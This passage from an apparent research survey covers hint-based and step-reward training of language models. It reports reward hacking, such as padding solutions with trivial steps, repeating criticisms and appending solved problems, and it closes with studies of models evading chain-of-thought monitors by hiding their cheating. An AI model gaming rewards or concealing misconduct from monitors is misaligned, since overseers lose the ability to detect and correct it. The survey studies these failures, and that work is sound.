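These drops do not prove that the hints did harm, because half a solution can leave the model very little to do. One training question calls N a magic number if writing N after any other number always gives a multiple of N, and asks how many magic numbers are below 130. The half-solution lists all nine, so the model only has to count them. Almost any model would do better with that hint, including one that had never trained with hints.

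A model can learn more than another and still have a larger drop in score when hints are removed. Suppose model A scores 60% with a hint and 40% without it, while model B scores 75% and 48%. Model B loses 27 points and model A loses 20, but B scores higher unaided. The fair comparison is therefore with the unaided score of a model that never had hints. The table gives average unaided pass@8 on four sets of competition problems.

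| Model | GRPO, no hints | Hint on every attempt (QuestA) | Hint on half the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.7% | 34.8% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.5% | 49.9% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.0% | 18.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.3% | 29.7% | 30.5% |

Constant hints slightly raised the Llama models' overall scores and lowered the Qwen models' by less than one point, far less than the 27-point fall might suggest. Compared with no hints, constant hints lowered all four models' scores on the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition, and raised them on the AMC, an easier one. The AIME result is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems.

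All four models scored 0.7 to 1.4 points higher after training with hints on half the attempts than after training with hints on every attempt, with the same number of attempts per question. This is better evidence for unaided practice than the smaller falls are, because it compares how well the models did without hints.

The researchers also tried to keep some of the hint's effect after removing the hint. They trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes. The vector makes the model's hinted solutions more probable than its unhinted ones when the prompt contains only the question. It recovered about half of the lost points on the training questions and raised the scores in the last column by 3.7 to 4.7 points on the competition problems.

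The vector is the same for every question, so it cannot contain answers. Part of a half-solution's effect must therefore be general, perhaps making the model work more carefully. Whether the gain is unaided depends on whether the vector counts as part of the model. The model needs no help from an overseer when it is used, but its trained weights do not produce the improvement without the vector.

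### Which questions get hints, and from when

Chen and colleagues tested two timing decisions in combination. They gave hints either from the start of training or only after ordinary GRPO had levelled off, meaning that neither the training reward nor validation accuracy had improved for more than ten steps. They also gave hints either for every question or only for those on which all the model's attempts had just failed. The table shows the unaided accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500 and GPQA.

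| When hints began | Which questions got them | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | Every question | 53.41% | 24.84% |
| From the start | Only failed questions | 56.06% | 27.63% |
| After GRPO levelled off | Every question | 53.09% | 26.62% |
| After GRPO levelled off | Only failed questions | 58.04% | 28.28% |
| No hints | None | 56.92% | 27.98% |

Which questions got hints mattered more than when the hints started. When hints started after GRPO had levelled off, limiting them to failed questions raised the MATH-500 score from 53.09% to 58.04%. Waiting for GRPO to level off added about two points if only failed questions got hints, and nothing if every question did.

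Three of the four schedules did worse than training with no hints. The best one beat it by 1.1 points on MATH-500, about six problems, and by 0.3 points on GPQA, less than one question. This is stronger evidence that badly timed hints do harm than that well-timed hints help much. Chen and colleagues suggest that unnecessary hints interfere with learning to work independently. Another reason is that a hint on a question the model usually solves can make every attempt succeed, so the group no longer contains both successes and failures.

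In a separate training log for Qwen3 4B, the share of questions that the model solved at least once stayed near 66% under ordinary GRPO. The share rose during training when the model received hints for questions it had failed, even when Chen and colleagues counted only attempts made before a hint was added. This suggests that practice with hints helped the model solve some previously unsolved questions without them.

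A run of failures is an imperfect sign that a model needs help. A model with a 10% chance of solving a question fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, so the rule gives hints on some questions the model could have solved with a few more attempts. These mistakes probably do little harm, because a group of eight failures would have taught the model nothing.

### Strengthening a hint until an attempt succeeds

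An overseer that waits for failure still has to choose how strong the hint should be. The method in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, called SAGE, finds the strength by trial:

1. The model makes eight attempts without a hint.
2. If all eight fail, a copy of the model that can see the reference solution writes a weak hint, and the model makes eight more attempts with it.
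3. If those fail too, the model tries again with a medium hint and then with a detailed one.
4. The rule stops at the first level that produces a success, and the model trains on the attempts from that level.

On the quartic, the weak hint might be that only even powers of x appear, the medium hint to try a substitution, and the detailed hint to set t = x² and write the quadratic. If only one attempt in eight succeeds at some level, SAGE doesn't move to a stronger hint, because the group already contains both successes and failures.

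The resemblance to a tutor's hint sequence is deliberate, since the prompt for writing hints describes the model as a tutoring assistant. But SAGE moves to the next hint level only after eight failures, so the model, unlike a student, cannot skip to the most revealing level. The model also has to restart the problem on each attempt, whereas Andes keeps the student's correct steps and gives a hint about the next one.

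SAGE begins without a hint every time a question comes up, so hints fade without a fixed schedule. As Llama 3.2 3B trained, fewer questions needed hints. A variant, SAGE-Light, raises the hint level for the next pass through the questions if fewer than 35% of attempts succeeded, and never lowers it. SAGE-Light scored 0.4 to 1.1 points lower than SAGE on all three models tested but took about half the time. The gap cannot be attributed to fading alone, because SAGE also reacts to failures immediately and makes more attempts.

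The researchers tested the choice of hint level more directly on 4,500 questions that Qwen3 4B had never solved in an earlier training run. Raising the level only when needed led to an average unaided score of 59.2%, compared with 58.3% for always using the medium hint. Keeping the hints up to date made more difference. With medium hints, the score was 58.3% when the model rewrote them throughout training and 55.4% when it wrote them once at the beginning. Using ten different prewritten hints per question recovered only 0.9 of those 2.9 points, so variety was not the main reason for the gap. But with detailed hints, rewriting made almost no difference in a shorter run (57.1% against 57.0%).

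The method with one-sentence hints left the hint out of the update. SAGE tested the same omission with everything else unchanged, and the score fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. The paper attributes the drop to the update no longer matching the conditions under which the model wrote the solution.

Scaf-GRPO, another method from 2025, also works through prepared tiers of hints when a model fails, but a stronger model writes them. It adds the hinted attempts to the same group as the unhinted ones, whereas all the attempts in a SAGE group have the same prompt. In the SAGE paper's tests, Scaf-GRPO with hints from GPT-5.2 averaged slightly below GRPO on mathematics for all three models: 21.5% against 21.9%, 41.0% against 41.1%, and 68.5% against 68.7%. These tests compared a competing method with the paper's own and matched only batch size and number of steps, so Scaf-GRPO might do better with settings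 chosen for it. Still, the result suggests that a hint sequence does not guarantee an improvement.

### Shortening hints on a schedule

A trainer can also decide in advance when to reduce the hints. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original version of QuestA shows the model 50% of each solution for the first 100 training steps and 25% after that. POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), a 2026 method, also gives the model partial solutions. "On-policy" means that the model writes all the attempts it learns from, unlike in LUFFY.

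QuestA reported a gain from hints, while the Qwen3 experiment found small losses. QuestA's model, Nemotron 1.5B, averaged 61.1% on five sets of competition problems, compared with 60.4% for a model that trained without hints for nearly twice as many steps. One likely reason for the difference is that QuestA filtered its questions by difficulty, while the Qwen3 experiment used 15,000 questions chosen at random from a larger set. Many of the Qwen3 hints therefore probably went to questions the model could already solve, and Chen and colleagues found hints harmful in that case. The Qwen3 run also lasted only about 117 steps, so even the original timetable would have left little time for training with shorter hints.

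In *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted models to reason in the language of the question instead of drifting into English. In a pilot study, they trained Qwen2.5 7B with a constant share of a solution in the prompt, translated into each language. The model earned more reward in training than one trained without hints but did worse on the test, where its answers grew longer and more repetitive. The training reward was misleading, as it was in the experiment with one-sentence hints.

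Their method, LANG, therefore begins with the whole solution and shortens it along a cosine curve. If T is the step at which hints end, the share shown at step t is:

share = ½ × [1 + cos(π × t ÷ T)]

The share is 100% at the start, 85% a quarter of the way through, 50% at halfway and 15% at three quarters. A straight-line schedule would give 75%, 50% and 25% at the last three points, so the cosine schedule gives more help early and less later. Fan and colleagues found that the cosine schedule worked better than a straight line or an exponential curve, which removes help fastest at the beginning.

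LANG shortens the solution from the end, so the model takes over the last steps first. In backward fading, human students take over steps in the same order. When Fan and colleagues removed the same amount of text from random places instead, performance fell sharply. A solution with gaps may be harder to follow than a shorter one that is coherent up to the point where it stops.

The end date T also depends on the language. Fan and colleagues divided languages into three groups by how much text is available in them, with English and French in the highest group and Thai and Swahili in the lowest. They turned off hints for a group once a running average of the share of questions with mixed results passed a threshold. A low threshold helped the high-resource languages, in which the model was ready to practise without hints, but hurt the low-resource ones. A threshold of 0.4 gave the best balance.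 This resembles the expertise reversal effect, since the model needed hints for longer in its weaker languages.

But under this rule, the model's work with hints determines whether it is treated as ready to work alone. Having many mixed groups shows that the hinted task is usefully difficult, but the model might still fail the same questions without hints. An occasional attempt without the hint would test readiness better.

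On two multilingual benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B scored 28.6% and 15.6% when trained with LANG, and 26.3% and 13.9% when trained with the same kind of reward but no hints. An answer counted as correct only if the reasoning was in the right language. Keeping the full hint throughout training also did worse than LANG, which is the more direct evidence for withdrawing hints.

### An AI overseer that writes, tests and withdraws guidance

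All these rules adjust hints by counting successes, without asking why the model fails. In AutoScaffold, Zhang and colleagues have an AI overseer, GPT-5.5, read the failures. Every ten training steps it goes through the same procedure:

1. **Measure.** The model attempts tasks held out from training, both without guidance and with the current guidance.
2. **Investigate.** The overseer can make up to 15 requests for success rates, single attempts, all the attempts on one task, or its own recent decisions.
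3. **Write.** It drafts advice for a whole class of tasks and sets how often that advice will appear in prompts, up to half the time. In mathematics, it also adjusts how much of each problem's solution to show.
4. **Test.** The model tries the held-out tasks with the new advice, and the overseer compares the result with those from the first step.
5. **Decide.** The overseer adopts the new advice, keeps the old, combines them or removes the advice altogether.

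Its instructions are to start withdrawing advice once the model succeeds more than half the time without help. Unlike LANG's switch, this rule is based on the model's unaided performance.

One update shows how this works in ALFWorld, a text game in which the model does household chores by typing commands. After 30 steps, the model succeeded in 6.2% of heating tasks without guidance. The overseer read four failures and found 38 actions at the coffee machine or the stove and none at the microwave, the only appliance that heats things in the game, so it wrote advice to use the microwave. When examining objects under a lamp, the model kept trying an invalid command and never switched the lamp on, so the overseer wrote advice for that task too. It also wrote advice for putting away two objects.

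On 30 held-out games of each kind, the model succeeded in 12 with the new heating advice, nine with the old advice and two with none. The new lamp advice tied with the old at nine, and the overseer adopted the new advice for both heating and lamps. With the advice for two objects, the model succeeded in three games, one fewer than with no advice, so the overseer dropped it. Differences of one or three games in 30 could easily be due to chance, so the overseer may drop some useful advice and adopt some useless advice based on this test.

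By the next update, unaided success had risen from 6.2% to 16.7% on heating tasks and from 19.6% to 34.7% on lamp tasks. It rose even more on cleaning tasks, from 21.6% to 47.4%, although the overseer had not changed the cleaning advice, so ordinary training must account for some of the improvement. The overseer removed the lamp and heating advice three and four updates later, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues then trained versions of the model with parts of the procedure changed or removed. All scores are for ALFWorld without guidance.

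| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 93.9% |
| Updates every 20 steps | 90.4% |
| Updates every 5 steps | 90.1% |
| No guidance in training | 86.7% |
| Guidance in every prompt | 86.0% |
| Fixed sample of failures, with no requests or memory | 85.3% |
| New guidance used without testing it first | 79.8% |
| Fixed guidance throughout | 78.6% |

The version with guidance in every prompt is the clearest evidence for withholding help. The overseer produced the advice in the same way, but the model never practised without it, and the whole benefit disappeared. This version scored 86.0%, compared with 86.7% for no guidance. The test has 140 games, so the difference is about one game, and constant guidance did no clear harm.

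Untested guidance did about seven points, or ten games, worse than no guidance. Advice for a class of tasks stays in use for ten steps, so a bad instruction can affect many updates before the overseer can correct it. Even a noisy test on 30 games may catch the worst advice. So even when an overseer can explain a few failures convincingly, it should check the explanation on other tasks.

The 15-point loss with fixed guidance could come from unsuitable advice as well as from failing to update it. Zhang and colleagues used a ready-made collection of skills that another team had published for its own method, rather than freezing their own overseer's advice.

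In a better test of updating the advice, the researchers made three copies of the partly trained model at several points between steps 20 and 80. They trained each copy for 20 more steps, one with the new advice, one with the previous advice and one with none. The copy with the new advice did best at every point. Because the three copies started out identical, this isolates the benefit of revising the advice, though only over a short period.

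The 86.7% for training without guidance comes from another team's paper, which seems to have averaged the six kinds of task differently. A simple average of that team's six scores is 84.6%, so the full method's advantage may be closer to nine points than seven. AutoScaffold also helped on tasks that involve searching for information to answer questions. It raised accuracy by 3.8 points on the two question sets used in training and by 4.1 points on five others, which is good evidence of transfer.

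In the ALFWorld run that Zhang and colleagues describe in most detail, the overseer wrote step-by-step procedures in the first 50 steps and removed most of them over the next 30. It then brought back short reminders to address the remaining errors, such as a reminder to leave the first object alone after putting it down. A timetable that only reduces help would have left these later errors unaddressed.

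At step 100 of the mathematics run, the overseer showed more of the solution, where it could, for problems on which every attempt had failed, and less for problems the model usually solved. Increasing the share of the solution shown from 25% to 50% led to at least one success on 86 of 117 problems that the model had previously failed on every attempt. When every attempt had succeeded, reducing the share by about ten percentage points was mostly safe, but larger reductions sometimes made the model fail every attempt again.

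Starting from QuestA's model and problems, AutoScaffold reached 62.4% in 350 training steps, while QuestA reached 61.1% in 1,100. With Qwen3 4B, however, AutoScaffold's overseer, which investigated failures, scored about the same as SAGE's rule of strengthening the hint until an attempt succeeded (70.1% and 70.0%, both above GRPO's 68.7%). The overseer may have less to add in mathematics because the reference solutions already supply the method, whereas in ALFWorld it had to find out what the model was missing.

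Most hints in the mathematics run never disappeared. The average share of the solution in the prompt rose from 28.7% to 33.7% over the first 100 steps and was still 26.7% at the end. But unaided success on held-out problems rose from 28.8% at step 80 to 38.3% at step 160. A model can therefore get better at solving problems unaided while it still gets partial solutions in training, as long as it has to finish them itself. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether removing the hints completely would have led to a larger gain.

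## Training experiments on judging each step and explaining errors

An overseer can respond to the model's attempt instead of giving a hint beforehand. The overseer must then choose how small a piece of the work to judge and whether to explain the errors. Human students benefit from feedback on each step but gain little from anything finer, so marking each step is a natural place to start with models.

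### Marks on answers and marks on steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of feedback on final answers and feedback on each step, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems. They counted wrong answers and right answers reached through at least one faulty step. Some versions of the model began by imitating solutions that people had written. At test time a second model, the reward model, picked from 96 attempts at each problem. It had learned to recognise good work either from final answers alone or from final answers and people's marks on 9,856 steps.

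| How the model trained | Reward model learned from | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions, then rewards for right answers | Final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Written solutions, then rewards from the reward model | Final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Written solutions, then rewards from the reward model | Final answers and steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

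Uesato and colleagues contrast the 12.4% with the 3.8% and conclude that sound reasoning requires process supervision or a reward model that emulates it. But the written solutions seem to account for most of the difference, since step marks added nothing measurable once the model had trained on those solutions. Reward models trained on final answers also agreed more closely with people's step marks than with the final-answer labels, so they may already have been checking steps. The counts of faulty steps are rough, since the 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to object to a step and 22.8% if one objection were enough.

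*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A version of GPT-4 learned to predict these labels, then scored each new solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. From many attempts at each problem, this reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

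The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with small models that all learned from the same solutions. The large reward model marked the steps instead of people. The small models trained on step marks did better at every amount of data. This is good evidence that step marks train a better judge, but the researchers did not use the judge to train the model that wrote the solutions, so that model would lose the whole improvement without the judge to pick among its attempts.

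### Are step marks necessary?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data cover enough of the relevant behaviour, learning from final results is statistically no harder than learning from step marks, "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps. Step marks could still save a great deal of data, because those factors can be large. For example, a factor equal to the square of the number of steps would be 2,500 for a 50-step solution.

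The paper also proves that trainers can get good step scores without human marks if they can check answers or have a model continue from any point. A step's score is its advantage, which is how much it improves the chance of success compared with the model's typical next step. A trainer can estimate this by having the model finish the solution many times from each point. A true but useless step would score zero, whereas a judge that only checks correctness would approve it.

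Reward models that score each step can now be used to improve the model that writes the solutions. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained a reward model on synthetic checks of solutions, without using known answers, and then used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on competition mathematics than one trained with right-or-wrong rewards based on the true answers. To achieve this, the researchers had to stop the model from exploiting the scores in several ways.

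### How models exploit step scores

When the average correctness of the steps made up 40% of the reward, the model in *ScalePRM* split simple operations into many tiny steps. Splitting a correct step raises the average even if the final answer is still wrong. In the faulty solution to the quartic, for example, two of the three lines are correct, so the average is 0.67. If the model split the first line into ten trivial rearrangements, 11 of the 12 lines would be correct and the average would be 0.92.

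Another rule divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, and the model put its whole solution into a single step. Models also appended unrelated problems that they had already solved. The researchers countered these exploits with penalties on steps and format rules that allowed one final answer and nothing after it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several other studies in which models added needless correct steps or used very few steps, without getting more answers right.

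*Stop Summation* (2025) proposes valuing a solution by its worst step instead of the sum of its steps. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 1.9, and five filler steps at 0.9 would raise it to 6.4, while the minimum would stay at 0.1. Using the minimum removes the reward for padding, but a solution written as one long step has only one chance to receive a low score. The paper reports that models learned to write a single very long step when the trainers compared each solution's step rewards with the group's average per step. Comparing rewards token by token avoided this problem.

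Some models wrote no real steps. The reward model read each solution from the beginning, so it scored the opening text before reading what followed, and it gave meaningless openings high scores. In one run, the trainers doubled the weight of the step rewards, and the run collapsed at training step 365 even though the model also received a reward for correct answers.

Another remedy is to phase out the step rewards during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit video with software tools and rewarded good working habits, such as inspecting the footage, as well as the result. After update 30, the reward for good habits kept rising while the reward for results fell. The model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final edit. The researchers instead tried reducing the weight of the habit reward to zero between updates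 20 and 30. This removed most of the harm, but the average score on three kinds of task was 0.568, only slightly above the 0.559 from training on results alone.

These failures fit the shaping theorem, since marks for correct steps do not cancel when a model pads its work.

### Detailed rubrics as rewards

A rubric divides a judgement into a list of points that each earn credit. It gives more detail than a single score for the whole answer, but a model can exploit it by covering more points instead of doing better work. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a closely related case, in which a model learned to criticise answers and was rewarded for matching criticisms written by people.

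At first the reward was recall, the share of the human criticisms that the model also made. The model learned to make too many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. The researchers then switched to F1, which also penalizes criticisms the humans did not make. If the humans made three criticisms and the model included those three in a list of twelve, its recall would be 1.0 but its F1 only 0.4.

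In longer runs the model also learned to raise its F1 score by repeating identical criticisms. Its responses grew very long, and the reward for matching rose while the reward for correct judgements fell. The researchers then told the program that compared the criticisms to check for repetition first. An overseer who rewards rubric points should therefore count each point once, penalise irrelevant ones and track a separate measure of the result. The survey of reward models lists Posterior-GRPO, a method for code generation that makes the reward for reasoning depend on what happens when the code runs. This limits the reward a model can get for reasoning that looks good but accompanies bad code.

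### Turning an explanation into training

A score cannot tell a model why its work is wrong. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed a way to train on written feedback, called SDPO:

1. The model attempts a question and receives feedback, such as an error message that names the line where its program crashed.
2. The trainers put this feedback into the prompt of the same model, which now acts as a "self-teacher".
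3. The self-teacher writes no new solution. It goes through the original attempt and computes how probable each possible next token is, given the feedback.
4. The update moves the model's probabilities towards the self-teacher's, with only the question in the model's prompt.

The last stage differs importantly from GRPO with hints because it trains the model directly on the prompt it will have in use. The feedback also affects some tokens more than others. In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The self-teacher's probabilities changed mainly where the code set the end of the range. On the quartic, an explanation about products equal to −1 should make the third line less probable without affecting the two sound lines, whereas GRPO would penalise all three equally.

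Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming-contest problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. The model solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The final evaluation used a larger set of tests for the same problems. The model therefore kept its improvement without feedback, but this isn't evidence that the improvement transfers to new problems.

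The researchers also averaged the self-teacher's judgements into one number per attempt, which is no more detailed than an ordinary score. SDPO still beat GRPO, so the written feedback helped even without judgements of individual tokens. Adding those judgements improved the results further.

The content of the feedback also mattered, and combining error information with a correct solution worked best. After 60 steps, the model scored 39.9% when the self-teacher received only error messages and test results, 42.6% when it received only a correct solution from the model's own attempts, and 48.3% when it received both.

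On science questions and tool use, where the environment gave only a score, SDPO used successful attempts as feedback for failed ones. It averaged 70.2% on questions kept out of training, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Most of that lead came from one model on chemistry, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. Across the other nine combinations of model and subject, SDPO's average lead was about one point, and GRPO scored higher in three.

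SDPO also needs a model that can use feedback. It beat GRPO by a wide margin with the larger Qwen3 models but only slightly with the smaller ones, and an older model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave the self-teacher a full reference solution instead of feedback on the attempt. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems. "Best" means the highest score on each set at any point in training.

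| Model | Before training | Imitating written solutions | GRPO, best | Self-teacher, best | Self-teacher, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 43.4% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% | 63.4% |

Training models to copy the written solutions lowered their scores, while training them with a self-teacher that could see the solutions raised their scores. For the two larger models, the self-teacher's lead over GRPO was under one point, which could easily be luck because the researchers chose the best point in training by its test score. It is clearer that the self-teacher method used less computation, since it took one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per question, while GRPO took eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

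### Learning from information the model will lack

A self-teacher can pass on habits that make sense only for a model that can see the solution. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that models trained by Zhao and colleagues' method began to cite a "reference solution" that was not in their prompt. One model rechecked its calculation because it contradicted this imaginary solution. Such references became more common throughout 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

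Yang and colleagues trace the problem to a gap that honest learning cannot close. The quartic has at least two good solutions. One substitutes t = x², and the other rewrites the left-hand side as (x² − 1)² − x² and factorises it. Suppose the self-teacher gives the substitution a probability of 0.9 when its prompt contains the first solution and 0.1 when it contains the second, and each is equally likely. A model that has neither solution can do no better than 0.5. The average divergence that remains is:

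0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.37

This remainder is the mutual information between the next token and the hidden solution. The model can reduce it only by memorising which solution goes with which question. Yang and colleagues argue that training updates push the model towards memorising once it has learned what it legitimately can. They prove that the gap exists, but not that it leads to memorising, though that explanation fits the experiments.

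*PAST* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a perfect self-teacher teaches the model nothing. The task is to write a string of all ones or all zeros, and the model writes each digit at random. The self-teacher is shown the last digit of the model's attempt and repeats it throughout, so its own strings are always correct. But that last digit is equally likely to be one or zero. Averaged over attempts, the self-teacher therefore gives one and zero equal probability, as the model already does. For strings of ten digits, the model's success rate stays at 0.2%.

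Training with the hidden solution can also teach a model to stop checking its work. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" in a reasoning model's answers to 100 problems. The answers averaged 183 such words and 13,054 tokens without help, but only nine such words and 1,873 tokens when the prompt included a full solution.

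The researchers then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers each, either unaided or solution-guided. On AIME 2024, the original model scored 54.8%, the copy trained on unaided answers 51.0%, and the copy trained on solution-guided answers 20.2%. Macar and colleagues' experiment had left open whether training on answers written with help would reduce checking. This result suggests that it can, with a large loss of accuracy, although the guided answers were also much shorter, which may explain some of the loss. SDPO with full solutions lowered the same model's AIME score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly.

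The evidence of harm is mixed. *CEPO* (2026) reports that SDPO and Zhao and colleagues' method both left a model scoring lower on four of five benchmarks than it had before training. But *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) tracked a model on TauBench, a test of agents that use tools, and found that it did not leak more information as training went on. Kim and colleagues suggest that confident, brief answers do well on a narrow range of tasks, such as chemistry questions of one type, but fail on unfamiliar mathematics.

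Yang and colleagues' remedy restricts what the self-teacher controls. The right-or-wrong reward determines whether training makes an attempt more or less probable, and the self-teacher determines only how the credit or blame is shared among the attempt's tokens. On five benchmarks that combine images and text, the model averaged 51.5% before training, 52.5% with Zhao and colleagues' method, 53.9% with GRPO and 56.2% with the remedy. The gain is surprisingly large given that, with the settings they report, the self-teacher could alter a token's weight by at most 10% and its influence fell to zero after 50 of the 200 steps, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

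### Does the improvement come from the solution?

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested what the solution contributes by withholding it from the self-teacher. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or answer directly. The largest gains came when the self-teacher used the reasoning mode and the model practised and was tested in the direct mode. In that setup, models scored 15.2 points higher at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 points higher at 8 billion when their self-teachers had only the problem than when they also had the solution. The models had mostly learned habits from their own reasoning mode.

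The solution did help the self-teachers solve problems. On problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed twelve times, its success rate rose from 1% to 64%. But when Qiu and Agarwal showed the self-teachers the openings of attempts that already contained an error, the self-teachers flagged only 13% to 26% of them, even with the solution in the prompt. Human tutors are much better at noticing errors. A self-teacher can use the solution to work out the answer again and continue correctly without locating the mistake, so it may have little information about the mistake to pass on.

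Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, varied the content instead of removing it. They compared the full solution, a named strategy, a general way of framing the problem, the problem's category and the answer alone. The table gives average best scores on three competition sets.

| Model | Before | Full solution | Strategy | Framing | Category | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
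| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.9% | 43.9% | 40.8% | 42.8% | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.3% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.1% | 66.7% | 68.2% | 66.9% | 67.2% | 66.8% |

The full solution worked best for the smallest model, while all three abstract hints worked better for the larger ones, though these differences were small. The category label, about 18 tokens naming the type of problem, produced nearly as much improvement as the full solution, or more. Like Qiu and Agarwal's result, this suggests that much of the benefit depends little on the details of the solution.

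*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, offers a rule for choosing what information to include. Information is safe if the model could work it out from what it will have in use, and harmful if the model would have to presuppose or memorise it. For the quartic, this rule allows telling the model that only even powers of x appear, but not giving it the value (√5 + 1)/2. Drawing on research on human transfer, *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) similarly proposes giving the self-teacher the structure of a problem instead of one complete solution.

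### Corrections that last only as long as the prompt

An overseer can also put feedback in the prompt and ask the model to try again, without training it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each failure, another model with access to the correct answer wrote feedback that did not reveal it. Detailed feedback helped much more than saying only "the answer is wrong". On AIME 2024, detailed feedback raised Llama 4 Maverick's final score by 26.7 points, to 73.3%.

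Even so, every model scored lower than it would have if it had acted on all the feedback. The best models were 15–25% below that level on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Most of the remaining errors occurred because models failed to use clear and accurate feedback, not because the feedback was bad. Making the answers more random and rejecting repeated wrong ones only partly closed the gap. These models were from early 2025, and newer ones may respond better.

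*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) is more encouraging. On realistic examples, feedback raised the share of problems fixed in a response from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The small model gained more points but had more left to fix. Feedback resolved about 63% of the problems the large model would otherwise have missed, compared with 36% for the small model. This fits Hübotter and colleagues' finding that larger models make better self-teachers, since self-teaching only works if the model uses the feedback in its prompt.

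Help in the prompt can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to predict the mistake a larger model was likely to make on a question about an image, and to add a warning to the question. Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 78.3% to 84.3%. The warnings corrected 49% of its wrong answers but made 6% of its right answers wrong. Across all the models and benchmarks, they made between 1% and 16% of right answers wrong.

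Hints that turn right answers wrong matter more for a better model, because it has more right answers to lose. Without hints, Claude 4.5 Opus answered 91.0% of the same questions correctly. The hints corrected 38% of its errors, which raised accuracy by 3.4 points, but they also made 3% of its right answers wrong, which lowered it by 2.8 points. The net gain was only 0.6 points. Hou and colleagues suggest giving hints only on questions where the small model predicts a failure. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' training worked best with hints only on failed questions.

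## What laboratories report about correcting a model's conduct

Most experiments with hints and step marks use problems whose answers a program can check. Misconduct, such as cheating on a task, deceiving the overseer or taking reckless risks, is harder to correct because the finished work may still pass every check. An overseer can penalise only the misconduct it detects, so a model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the overseer does not notice.

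*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses when training favours breaking safety rules over keeping them. An agent gets a reward for completing its mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose the reward is 1, the penalty is 0.5, and an agent completes 40% of its missions if it keeps the rules and 80% if it breaks them. Keeping the rules then earns 0.4 per mission on average. If the monitor catches 60% of violations, breaking the rules earns 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. If it catches 95%, breaking the rules earns only 0.325.

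Baum argues that when breaking the rules earns reward, training favours an agent that treats the rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what its trainers want. The virtual dog that went round in circles for treats had the same fault. More training could then make the agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. Baum's argument is about incentives, but laboratories had already reported something similar in training runs.

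### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act, and an overseer can search it for signs of misconduct. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), GPT-4o effectively monitored o3-mini, a stronger model, by reading its reasoning during programming tasks. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that, for one way of cheating on software tests, a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of cases, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

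The researchers then made the monitor's judgement part of the reward. With light training, this produced more capable and better-behaved agents. But according to Naru News, a model penalised for its reasoning still cheated, though less often, and stopped mentioning cheating in what it wrote. That would undo the benefit of reading the reasoning. In the example above, if the monitor's detection rate fell from 95% back to 60%, breaking the rules would again increase the model's expected reward.

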